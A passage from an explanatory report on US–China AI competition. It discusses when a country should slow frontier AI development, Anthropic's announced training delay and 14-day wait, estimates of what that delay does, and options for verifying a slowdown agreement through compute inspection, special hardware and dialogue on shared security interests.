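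When the damage is 14, each country prefers to do what the other does, whether that is holding back or accelerating. It should hold back only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will. Inspections could provide that confidence. They are therefore most useful once both governments believe that the shared danger is greater than the prize for winning, which is also when Root expects cooperation to become possible. Governments that doubt the danger would need some other reason to slow down.

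Anthropic, one of the leading companies, has chosen to slow down slightly. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

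In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and is uncertain. But a small effect is plausible, because the company's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, and other companies haven't stopped.

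Anthropic's 14-day wait acts directly on link 1, because it delays when each new model starts to help build the next. If each model is the company's best research tool for three months, the wait takes away about a sixth of that time. But its better security and delayed releases also close some of the channels through which followers catch up. China might therefore find it harder to keep up with a more cautious Anthropic, and harder to tell how far behind it was.

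### Verification and talks with China

An agreement to go slower would need to let each side check that the other was complying. Brundage thinks inspectors should start with compute, because large data centres are hard to hide and only a few companies supply the chips. Governments can already make informed estimates of how much compute others have.

But knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are running or how good the algorithms are. One country may also secretly control a data centre in another. Brundage hopes that special hardware could eventually confirm how a company was using its chips without revealing the company's secrets. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such technology might take several years to develop, which may be too slow if AGI is close.

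Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, perhaps with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. This could help prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not remove the fear in Schmidt's scenario, where a private company's automated research makes the leader dangerous.

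Hendrycks and Khoja think governments won't accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could supply one. But Wildeford and Delaney expect American politicians who negotiate under such a threat to be accused of giving in to blackmail. An agreement would be easier to defend at home if it dealt with dangers that both countries already recognised.

Brundage suggests several places to start. Neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Both probably also want to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Companies or governments could give notice before releasing a major new model, and let researchers visit each other's laboratories.

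Talks since the May 2026 summit have not got as far as limits on frontier AI. Mueller recommends that the two countries use dialogue to look for shared interests, which could make the present situation at least slightly more acceptable to both.

Security may be the hardest of these shared interests to agree on. Brundage thinks the United States and China could both want a minimum standard of protection for the world's five to ten most capable AI projects, since neither would want a criminal group or a small state to steal from them. But a standard that kept out Chinese spies would also remove one of China's ways of catching up. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips, and many in Washington would see that as giving away the lead.
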